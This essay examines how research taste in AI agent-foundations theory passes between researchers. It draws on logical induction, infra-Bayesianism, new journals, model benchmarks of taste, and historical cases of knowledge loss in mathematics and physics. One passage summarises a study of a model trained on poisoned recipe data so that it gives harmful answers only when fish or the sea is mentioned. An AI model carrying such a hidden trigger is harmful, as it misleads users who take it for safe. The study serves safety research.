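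LessWrong's annual review is slower and probably better. According to a notice on the 2024 conference announcement *Announcing ILIAD*, the review picks the posts "that have most stood the test of time", and the site features the top fifty or so. Posts from 2024 became eligible only at the end of 2025, which gave readers time to see whether an idea led anywhere. People also review individual posts, sometimes their own. Of a dozen reviewed posts under the tag, six concern Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. A subject seems more likely to get reviews if a group is still working on it.

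Hand-picked lists are much shorter. *Theory*, part of a survey of AI safety research, has ten works under agent foundations, four under tiling and six under Kosoy's agenda. A beginner could read all of these in a few months, but wouldn't learn why the compilers left out everything else.

### Prices for unproved theorems

Logical induction is a good test of how much a reader can recover, because it is one of the field's best-known results and the paper is more than a hundred pages long. Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published the paper in 2016.

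The usual rules of probability give every theorem a probability of 1, including ones nobody has proved yet. They can't describe someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of π and thinks there is a 10% chance it is a 7. Garrabrant and his co-authors wanted a method that gives sensible probabilities to such claims and improves them with more computing time.

"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so its price serves as a probability. A slow program keeps producing proofs, and each proof settles some of the bets. The traders are also programs, and each day they use the prices to decide what to buy or sell. Each trader must decide in polynomial time, which roughly means reasonably fast. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited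 loss.

Suppose the market keeps charging $0.20 for claims that some digit of π is a 7, about digits that no fast program can predict. If one in ten of these claims is true, a trader can sell a share, wait for the proof, and then sell the next. It gains $0.20 on nine shares out of ten and loses $0.80 on the other, an average profit of $0.10 per share. After 1,000 shares it has made about $100, and its profits continue to grow. The criterion rules this out, so the prices have to settle at about $0.10.

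The trader has to wait for each proof because its possible losses must stay below some limit. If it sold 1,000 shares at once, it could lose $800 for all anyone knew until the proofs arrived, and if it kept selling larger batches, its possible losses would grow without limit.

The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day the algorithm considers a longer list of traders, caps what each can lose, and looks for prices at which their combined trades can make almost no money. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Wentworth's learners had practised on a disc, guarantees that such prices exist.

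### What a reader can't recover

A patient reader can get all of this from the paper, along with proofs that the prices settle and become consistent with each other in the long run. The paper also lists goals that earlier researchers proposed for this kind of reasoning, so readers can see which ones the new method meets.

They can also recover a justification for the criterion. Philosophers had long argued that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Nobody with limited computing time can avoid every such set, since recognizing one may require proving a hard theorem. "Logical Induction" therefore requires protection only against traders who also have limited computing time.

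One attempt from before the 2016 result is in print. Garrabrant and others proposed the Benford test, which concerns the first digits of numbers in an extremely fast-growing sequence. If these digits follow the usual pattern for such sequences, about 30.1% of them are 1s, and a good reasoner should arrive at this figure when it can't calculate the digits. Their algorithm passed the test. Comparing the two papers shows how the field's standards rose from one desirable behaviour to a criterion that implies many.

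Much less is in print about the attempts that never became a paper, or about how someone first thought of using traders. Readers can learn from a good justification why they should accept a definition, but a newcomer who wants to invent the next one also needs to know what the inventors tried first and why they gave it up.

It is also hard to find out what the five authors think of the criterion today. Soares now believes people should leave technical alignment to smarter successors, but that view is about the whole subject. Demski, who wasn't one of the five, argued in *Radical Probabilism* (2020) that logical induction shows a rational agent can change its beliefs without following the standard Bayesian rule. The Pittsburgh organisers still listed the topic for 2026, so people evidently still use it. But the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice, and its guarantees concern the long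 run, so the prices on any particular day could be terrible. The paper acknowledges these limits, but it can't cover how much they matter for a project its authors hadn't thought of, which an expert could judge in conversation.

### A theory that needed a video series

Readers found infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, harder to approach. It deals with a world too complicated to match any hypothesis an agent can hold. Suppose an agent is sure that every second digit in a stream is 0 and knows nothing about the others. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to give a probability to every possible stream, so it must invent probabilities for the other digits. An infra-Bayesian agent instead keeps the whole set of probability distributions that fit what it knows, and judges each action by its expected utility under the worst of them.

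If a ticket costs $0.90 and pays $1 when the next digit is 0, the agent buys it for the digits it is sure are 0, since it gains $0.10 under every distribution in the set. It refuses the ticket for the other digits because, in the worst case, the next digit is certain to be 1 and the agent loses $0.90.

The idea can be explained in two paragraphs, but the first posts, from 2020, developed it with a lot of unfamiliar mathematics. A beginner-friendly video series followed in September 2022. Its two-minute announcement post got 140 points, more than Kosoy's 42-minute post from 2021, which applied the theory to an agent's place in the physical world. In 2025 Brittany Gelb began another set of explanations with a post on what is inadequate about ordinary Bayesian reasoning, so five years after the theory appeared, somebody still saw a need to explain its motivation. Gelb later moved the proofs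 into separate posts.

Distilling a theory like this can put its ideas in a better order, add simpler examples and give readers a reason to care. Topologists once needed a whole book to do this for a single proof. Distillation is less useful for judging whether a theory is worth years of a reader's time, because most people who write explainers have already decided that it is.

David Matolcsi, who had studied the theory in Kosoy's MATS stream, tried to answer that question in *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023). It got 109 points, while a companion post comparing the theory's mathematical guarantees with classical ones got 9. Two months later he published a nine-minute non-technical explanation. On the same day he posted an objection to the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that fewer things happen, so it can't regard an empty world as better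 than one full of suffering. Marcus Ogren posted a version of the physical theory without the principle in April 2025.

Text worked well when Matolcsi published a complaint about an assumption, since anyone could read it and look for a way around the problem. But he had spent months near the theory's inventor before writing his review, so the review is better evidence that text can preserve taste than that a reader can acquire taste from text alone.

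Exercises may teach the checkable part of the subject better than explanations do. Iliad has released the materials from its month-long course. Udell says they include mathematical exercises with solutions and are for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Learners can use the solutions to find errors in their proofs without taking up a mentor's time.

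### Writing about method

Some researchers write posts about how they work. LessWrong's page on research taste collects such posts, and one of the best known is Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021). Christiano proposes a way to train an AI system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which that method produces a badly misaligned system. If he can, he changes the proposal and tries again. He plans for the worst case partly because one convincing story is enough to reject an idea, so he can get an answer in days without building anything.

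Christiano's procedure substitutes for experimental feedback, which agent foundations badly lacks. A reader can copy the procedure immediately, but judging whether a story is plausible still requires much of a researcher's taste. Christiano's worked examples and the 38 comments help with that judgment.

Mark Xu, one of the two people Evan Hubinger mentored in 2020, published a guide to theoretical research two years later. People can evidently write down some of what they learn from a mentor, but a guide like this is one person's summary of what worked and may leave out things the writer no longer notices doing.

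An interviewer can ask about what the posts leave out. In a 2024 case study, Chi Nguyen asked Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory and cooperation between AI systems, how he does conceptual research. Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP has published transcripts of conversations with Oesterheld and Wentworth, which take 92 and 58 minutes to read. A good interviewer asks why a researcher made an assumption, which the researcher can't skip as easily as in a paper. But the researcher is reconstructing decisions from memory, after learning how things turned out.

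A research journal avoids this problem because the writer records each decision before learning whether it was right. Thomas Kwa and Adrià Garriga-Alonso published part of Kwa's journal in November 2023, two months after his year with Soares ended. The post got 80 points and one comment. Published journals are rare, probably because they are tedious to read and few people want strangers to see their bad days. Neel Nanda thinks people learn research taste from decisions and their outcomes, so journals would be unusually useful for learning it.

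Comment threads preserve disagreements that a finished work would leave out, but they depend on who comments. Cole Wyeth's short post "We are confused about agency" had 37 comments by late February 2026, less than two weeks after it was posted, while several of Gelb's technical posts had none after months.

Alex Altair explains in *About this wiki* that he chose a wiki for Dovetail because a pre-paradigmatic field drawing on many disciplines is hard to present in a fixed order, and links let readers decide how much background they need. He asks readers to treat statements about agents as Dovetail's opinion and the mathematics from outside the field as uncontroversial. This is a useful warning for beginners, who often can't tell the two apart. In March 2025 he still wasn't happy with the wiki and thought it should be about twice as long.

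All these forms assume that learners will work out good method from examples or advice. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, from 2023, argues for teaching it directly. Its writer complains that much LessWrong research rests on intuition instead of established science and therefore doesn't "stack". He wants seminars on the philosophy of science because university students pick up good method from their advisers by "osmosis" over several years, while MATS participants have only months. One commenter called the letter "just wrong" in several ways and said that engineering experience teaches people to think concretely and makes it harder to stay wrong. The writer preferred to learn from other people's mistakes. MATS replied that it already ran workshops on research strategy and that its curriculum included Christiano's method of alternately building a proposal and breaking it.

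### Posts or papers

Altair thinks the community publishes too little in academic venues. He calls this "mostly an error" in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, and wants people to try harder to make their work legible to other researchers. He is open to the argument that aiming for papers would lead to more results, not just more papers.

But he says academic incentives practically require people to write papers that are harder to understand. He also chose not to force papers out of his first fellowship, because he had no results to report and thought the papers would mostly waste readers' time.

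The founders of the Alignment Forum thought an online forum could review work faster and more thoroughly than a journal. Posts also suit unfinished thinking. Payor wondered in his tiling post whether his main idea was just a hack, and an author writing for a referee has good reason to delete that doubt. If papers replaced posts, newcomers might get better-checked theorems but lose some of the remarks that teach research taste.

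The forum's reviewing has been uneven. *An Alignment Journal*, a 2026 post about plans for a new journal, acknowledges that posts reach readers very quickly and that a few get deep scrutiny. But experts seldom review any but the most popular work in depth, and universities don't reward them for doing so.

Researchers can use both the forums and academic publication. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) describe a publication meant to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. The first issue had nine workshop papers from Iliad's 2024 conference, and they planned a second for the August 2025 conference. They paid reviewers and had them write their own abstracts. The publication's website has no public comments because nobody had time to moderate them, but authors can post links to their papers on the forums. A reader asked for the site to link to those discussions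 so that people who found a paper could also find the argument about it.

### A journal for failed attempts

Alignment theory now has a journal too, the *Alignment Journal*. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced there that it opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026. Its founders had hoped to take the first submissions in April at the earliest. Kosoy is one of its eight senior editors, and Christiano is an adviser.

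*The Alignment Journal* explicitly includes agent foundations in its scope and says a submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular AI model or dataset disappeared. The editors also want more negative results, including attempts to formalise an idea that "failed for an articulable reason". Publishing these could fill some of the gap that logical induction illustrates, since a researcher would get credit for explaining why a promising definition didn't work. But the feeling that an approach is hopeless will stay out of print until someone can turn it into an argument.

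Each accepted paper will come with a summary by its reviewers. *An Alignment Journal* explains that the reviewers should say who the paper is for, what its main contribution is and where readers should be careful. A newcomer could read a paper, write their own summary and compare it with the reviewers'. This is close to Nanda's advice to predict a mentor's answer before asking, but it doesn't require a mentor.

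On 22 October, Alignment Journal listed four papers under review. One was about the theorem on world models that Santiago Cifuentes proved at Dovetail, and it had one of the two reviewers it needed. Another was about the fragility of value, the topic Winter Cross worked on at Dovetail, and it had no reviewers yet. The journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, but it still has to find people who know the subject, and many of them are already mentoring.

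The journal also won't take everything the field writes. A reader asked whether it would accept speculative philosophy that wasn't clear even to its author, and gave some of Benson-Tilsen's essays as examples of what he hoped for. The sympathetic but cautious reply was that reviewers would have to be able to improve such work, and that looking even slightly unrigorous could hurt a new journal in a mathematical field. For now, work done before anyone has a definition will probably have to stay on the forums.

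### Whether AI models have learned taste by reading

AI models offer a test of whether anyone can acquire research taste from text alone. Developers have presumably trained them on more alignment research than any newcomer could read, and no researcher has supervised them through a project. The test is imperfect because developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and a human reader may learn more from the same page.

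*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) measured whether models can tell which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers prefer. All the proposals were for empirical work, such as training a model to misbehave in order to study it, rather than theory, so the results bear on agent foundations only indirectly.

A model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 comparisons. In each one, a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

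Researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion gave scores that matched its preference 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models ranged from about 41% to 60%. Only the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, beat chance, and only narrowly. It scored 48% with little time to reason and 60% with the most, so it may have picked up relevant knowledge that it uses only when it has time to think.

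Some of the errors have little to do with taste. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 comparisons where both proposals answered the same question.

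Baig and colleagues also gave the models examples of the researchers' past preferences, a small version of the library of worked examples that the Nintil essay proposed. The examples helped only some of the models. Models often used them to find simple rules, such as which techniques a researcher likes. Human learners could make the same mistake with Wentworth's "shoulder John" exercise, but a mentor who asked for their reasons would notice. A larger library might still work better, particularly if it explained the judgements.

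The researchers agreed with each other less than the 77% figure suggests. Before any filtering, their preferences matched the other pair's only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when researchers were strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. That last group had only 65 comparisons, so the improvement is uncertain. It suggests that discussion helped researchers recognise which of their judgements to trust, more than it improved all of their judgements.

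Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, which a careful second reading could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. A newcomer can't resolve these disagreements by rereading the proposal, because they depend on each researcher's own expectations and priorities.

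*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research*, a July 2026 study by Dani Roytburg and a colleague, tested a different part of taste. The two researchers took four empirical papers, hid every finding except the main one, and asked seven models to propose the missing experiments. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the seven, also judged whether each proposal matched an experiment in the original paper. It could have favoured its own proposals, though its scores don't suggest that it did. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together recovered all eight hidden findings in one paper but only two of seven in another.

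The difficult paper was about a model that gives harmful answers only when something in the question resembles its harmful training data. Its researchers had trained the model on ordinary recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish, and it looked safe until someone mentioned fish or the sea. The models suggested sensible follow-ups, such as poisoning every recipe except the fish ones. None of them suggested inoculation prompting, a method that asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it later, though five of the hidden findings were about it. Even after Roytburg and his colleague showed three of the models one of these findings, none of the three found the two deepest.

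This looks like a failure to connect two lines of research, and experienced people are often good at making such connections. But a model gets no credit for proposing an excellent experiment that the researchers didn't happen to run. A commenter objected that not every paper has a main finding followed by obvious supporting experiments. He also worried about the small number of papers, and pointed out that the study wrongly reported that two models had memorised a paper published after their training. Roytburg agreed that his memory test was poor and added a new one.

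Models do much better on problems where their attempts can be scored. Anthropic reports that its AI agents found a method for making a model less deceptive that outperformed experienced researchers' ideas. In related work, Anthropic concludes that choosing what to measure is replacing having and testing ideas as the main difficulty in alignment research. Choosing a definition plays a similar role in agent foundations, where nobody has a way to score definitions.

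A fairer test for this field would use theoretical proposals. Baig and colleagues mention a dataset closer to that, in which Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and others collected expert ratings of conceptual arguments. Repeating the TASTE procedure for agent foundations would take time from people who could otherwise be mentoring. On the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, the ratings and discussions took about 90 researcher-hours, which is as much meeting time as Demski would give two and a half MATS participants over twelve weeks.

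## Mathematics and science after their experts left

The programmes that now teach agent foundations are too new for us to know how good their students' judgement will become. But other fields have lost experts to new interests, exile and death, and in some cases we know what happened over the following decades.

### A proof that nobody under 40 knew

In 1981 Michael Freedman proved the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is about how to recognise a four-dimensional sphere. Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021) describes how mathematicians nearly lost the proof. Its main step, the disc embedding theorem, is easiest to understand on paper. If a curve crosses a straight line twice, once going up and once going down, the crossings count as +1 and −1 and add up to zero. You can then slide the curve off the line across the patch of paper between the crossings,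 which topologists call a Whitney disc.

In four dimensions, the things to separate are surfaces, and the disc between them may cross itself, which blocks the slide. A second disc would remove that crossing, but it may cross itself too, and so on forever. In the 1970s Andrew Casson studied the resulting infinite stack of discs, but he couldn't prove that it was equivalent to one flat disc. Freedman spent seven years proving this. He built almost all of the stack and almost all of the disc from the same pieces, then showed that the contents of the remaining gaps didn't matter.

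Freedman had worked nearly alone, and the ten or so experts who heard him present the proof that August were bewildered. One of them, Robert Edwards, needed two more days of conversation to see what Freedman was trying to do, and soon afterwards realised that it worked. Edwards then refereed the paper and wrote about a page of notes for each of its 50 pages. When the editors kept asking for a verdict, he told them the proof was correct, though he hadn't had time to check everything. The journal published the paper in 1982, when it was still an outline.

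Freedman moved on to other work and stopped lecturing on the proof. His 1990 book with Frank Quinn assumed background that almost nobody had. Peter Teichner, who learned the proof from Freedman in the early 1990s, says people could still learn it from someone who understood it, but not from the written sources. Many topologists assumed the theorem was true and used it to prove other theorems. Younger topologists increasingly chose different subjects, and Freedman says that eventually no one under 40 knew the proof.

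In 2013 Teichner asked Freedman to lecture on his proof by video for a semester, to 50 young mathematicians. Stefan Behrens led the work of turning the lectures into notes. Mark Powell and others gave new lectures from the notes in 2016 and kept adding details. The resulting book, *The Disc Embedding Theorem*, came out in 2021 with 20 contributors and almost 500 pages. The contributors found and fixed a handful of errors in Freedman's paper, explained the older topology he relied on, and listed open problems for readers to try. Several of the people involved have since published research that builds on his ideas.

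So text can eventually replace the expert, at least for a proof. But this took eight years of work on one theorem, and it began with Freedman himself explaining the proof again. Agent foundations might struggle to find 20 people for such a project. It would also be harder to finish. The book's editors could check whether each step of the proof followed from the last, and there is no similar check for an account of why researchers prefer one definition of trust to another. The field does have the advantage that most of the people who could explain those preferences are still working and willing to talk.

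### How Thurston emptied one field and filled another

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston describes unintentionally driving people out of a subject. As a graduate student, he began working on foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a closed book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settles which spaces have foliations. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it.

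Thurston didn't think researchers studying foliations had run out of questions. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he called for further work in the 1976 paper that supposedly ended the field. He especially wanted people to use his predecessors' geometrical methods, because his own methods made foliations hard to picture.

Gaël Meigniez has since proved an unexpected result by returning to Thurston's ideas. On the surface of a doughnut, parallel lines with the right slope wind round forever and come as close as you like to every point. Topologists call a foliation minimal if all its layers do this. A 1965 theorem of Sergei Novikov rules out minimal foliations on many three-dimensional spaces, including the sphere, because at least one layer has to close up. Meigniez showed that there is no similar restriction in higher dimensions, so the field still had at least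 one good problem when people left it in the 1970s.

Thurston blames the exodus partly on how he wrote. His papers depended on readers sharing his background, which was not yet standard in a young field. He also included remarks such as "the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the helical wobble of a foliation", which stayed mysterious to most readers. His other explanation is that he thought people wanted answers from him, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to get credit for.

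He behaved differently in his next field, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that all such spaces have a certain geometric structure, and proved this for a large class of them. While teaching a graduate course, he wrote notes that tried to convey how he really thought. Every couple of months he sent more notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Seminars worked through them, and readers told him that the notes were inspiring but that a single section had taken three weeks.

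Thurston focused mostly on definitions and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish proofs of theorems he knew how to prove. Other people found their own proofs and got credit for them. By the time he wrote the essay, in 1993, the subject was thriving. He concluded that mathematicians had needed to learn his ways of thinking more than his proof, and he doubted that anyone would prove the full conjecture by extending his proof. Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture about ten years later by a very different method.

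This is Thurston's own account, and the two fields differed in other ways. Three-dimensional geometry drew on many established subjects, so more people had a reason to learn it. Thurston also regretted that his approach led him to publish too little and lose touch with the subject as it developed, though he thought some of this was unavoidable. He says that to really give a research direction to a student, you have to avoid thinking very hard about it yourself.

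Agent foundations is similarly hard to enter, as the many attempts to explain infra-Bayesianism show. Getting credit is less of a problem inside the field, because nobody has come close to solving all its main problems. But mathematicians from elsewhere might get little credit in their own field for a theorem about trust between programs.

Thurston's explanation of why papers are a slow way to learn applies to both subjects. Two specialists can often pass on a new proof in minutes, using drawings, gestures and questions. The same proof takes an hour in a talk, and hours or days to read. These times assume a shared background. At a 1980 workshop, Thurston could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the analysts needed two minutes and the topologists needed the lecture. Some parts would have taken everyone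 an hour. Organizers of an agent foundations conference that invites philosophers, physicists and computer scientists should expect the same differences in background, with only five days to work through them.

He also describes how a field can lose its ideas while keeping its papers. A group of mathematicians who talk to each other can keep a way of thinking alive for years, even though their writing is much more formal. New people tend to take the writing literally, so the formalism gradually replaces the way of thinking. A newcomer who learns tiling only from published theorems could easily become good at proving more of them without sharing the dissatisfaction that Abram Demski and his co-authors felt with their own theorems.

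### Lasers that wouldn't work

The limits of learning only from papers were more obvious in laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces the spread of a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or staff had moved between the two. People also told him of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

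In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives one reason why somebody working from a circuit diagram might fail to build a working laser. The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working. Somebody with only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, too far from the electrode. A visitor to a laboratory with a working laser would see the frame built to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

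Even the experts didn't always know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins thinks that sharing this knowledge would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, but the British laboratories saw each other as competitors. Some answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, and one scientist admitted to telling the truth but "not the whole truth".

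Secrecy was therefore partly to blame for the failures, as it was for some at MIRI. The first articles on the laser were meant mainly to establish who had built it first. A later one included scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group that set out to follow it still began by phoning its authors. Sharing the knowledge in person also took a lot of time. One of the inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that requests for talks had halted the development programme for a full year.

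Collins acknowledges that his case suits his argument unusually well, since the field was new and much of the knowledge was visible in the equipment. Earlier studies had suggested that theorists aren't aware of learning much outside formal publications, though he thinks they may not notice where their ideas come from. A proof doesn't depend on equipment, and a reader with enough background can check it without visiting anyone. The failed go-betweens are more worrying for agent foundations, because much of its teaching now comes from people who, like Alex Altair when he ran Dovetail's first fellowship, know the field well but haven't produced the kind of result they want their students to produce.

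The laser builders also had a clear test of success, since a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins had no such test when he went on to study gravitational-wave detectors. In the early 1970s physicists disagreed about whether a good detector should detect anything, so he couldn't tell who had one. Agent foundations researchers still have a similar disagreement about what success would look like.

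Collins later suggested an easy way to make papers more useful, which was for scientists to report how hard a result was to get, for example that it took 17 months and about 165 attempts. The suggestion comes from *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a study of a Russian measurement of how long a small sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, which Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat. As Nintil recounts, one of the tricks was to grease the thread that held the crystal by running it across the bridge of the nose. A theorist could report difficulty in the same way by writing that a definition was the ninth one they tried, so that a newcomer who had failed with four would know that this was normal.

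Keeping the experts may not be enough either. Nintil also describes Fogbank, a material for nuclear weapons. Making it again took years and millions of dollars, even though the new team had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on it. Nobody on the original team had known that an impurity was essential.

### What students lost in 1933

In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger estimated how much the loss of an expert usually matters, which individual cases can't show. He used the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors. In 1933 and 1934, the government dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, who made up 18% of the total but whose work accounted for 47% of the citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

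Waldinger studied 690 people who received mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He compared how students' results changed over time in each department, because good students choose good departments, and simply comparing Göttingen with other departments would have credited its professors with talent its students already had. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of students who published well fell from 40% to 20% in a department that lost professors, and from 25% to 20% in one that didn't. The second department's decline suggests that the first would have fallen five points anyway, leaving 15 points attributable to the dismissals.

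Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often later papers cited its professors' work from 1925 to 1932, averaged over the professors. If three professors score 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2. Losing the best one lowers it to 1.5, but losing the weakest raises it to 2.5, and some departments did improve by this measure. He could therefore separate the effect of losing good professors from the effect of having fewer professors.

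A fall of one standard deviation in faculty quality reduced a student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10, and of ever having their work cited by 16. These are large effects, since only 24% of all the students published in a top journal, 19% became full professors and 30% received any citations. Times Higher Education reports that the students of highly cited professors suffered most.

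The professors who stayed were affected much less. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012) found that losing colleagues in the same department, even outstanding ones, didn't make physicists, chemists or mathematicians less productive. The 2009 version found that losing an average co-author did reduce a scientist's output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years. Mathematicians wrote too few papers together for him to measure this. In a summary of the paper, Waldinger's explanation is that young researchers depend on their department because they don't yet have a professional network outside it.

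Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to wartime bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. This is compatible with the finding about colleagues, because a department can shrink without its remaining members doing worse. Waldinger adds that losing star scientists did the most damage, since they attract other successful scientists.

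The circumstances were far worse than at MIRI. Most of the dismissed professors had to emigrate, and most of the few who stayed in Germany died in concentration camps or killed themselves. But in both cases, experts stopped teaching in one place for reasons unrelated to their students. The German results suggest that newcomers to agent foundations lost more in 2024 than experienced researchers did. Consistent with this, Demski and James Payor were both publishing on tiling within a year.

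The effect Waldinger found is unlikely to be the same size in agent foundations. German students spent about three years on a dissertation, and a professor forced into exile could hardly continue supervising them. MATS participants get far less time with a mentor, and Demski has continued to teach since he left MIRI. The outcomes Waldinger measured also depend on more than judgement, because a famous supervisor can recommend students for jobs and introduce them to editors. The students may therefore have lost contacts as well as training.

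Experts who leave one place can teach in another. In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger found that after Jewish chemists arrived from Germany, patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. This was mostly because new researchers entered those fields, not because people already there became more productive. Demski, too, may be meeting more newcomers now than he did at MIRI.

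### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that losing an eminent scientist can even be good for a field. They took their title from Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm to identify the small subfields each scientist worked in, by comparing the words and subject keywords of the scientist's recent papers with those of other articles. They then compared these subfields with those of similar scientists who hadn't died.

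After a star scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues found that the number of articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average, and that the additional articles were unusually likely to be highly cited. Most of the increase came from newcomers to the subfield, rather than the star's former rivals within it, and the newcomers drew on different earlier research.

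Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous scientist on the scientist's own subject. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. After a star was gone, collaborators could still keep outsiders out. Fewer entered where the remaining researchers were a close group, relied on a narrow set of techniques, or controlled funding and publication.

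Joshua Graff Zivin told Inverse that stars are very good for science, and that some of the newcomers will become stars and "arbiters of taste" themselves. The citations suggest that the newcomers chose their problems well, but could also mean that they brought readers from their old fields.

### Where the outsiders come from

The students Waldinger studied did worse without good professors, while the newcomers Azoulay studied did well after a leading expert died. The difference is probably that the newcomers already knew how to do research. They had trained in other subfields, presumably with mentors of their own, and the expert's death gave them an opening. If so, losing an expert can refresh a field only while other fields keep producing people who are able and willing to move in.

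The life sciences have plenty of such people. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Agent foundations is smaller still. If researchers publish five papers on tiling in a year, an 8.6% increase adds less than half a paper. The stars in the study also left behind subfields with well-established methods, so an outsider could see what the open questions were.

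MIRI's leaders also haven't disappeared the way Azoulay's stars did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still publicly advise against attempting technical alignment now. A newcomer may find this more discouraging than a famous rival, since a rival at least thinks the problem is worth working on. The remaining researchers form a close group with its own vocabulary and forums, the kind that outsiders in the life sciences tended to avoid.

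Some new ideas seem to be entering the field, such as Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics. But Shai's work began while MIRI still had its team, so MIRI's exit can't have made it possible. PIBBSS had deliberately recruited people like him. Thurston similarly brought people into three-dimensional geometry by leaving theorems for them to prove while he was still there to answer their questions.
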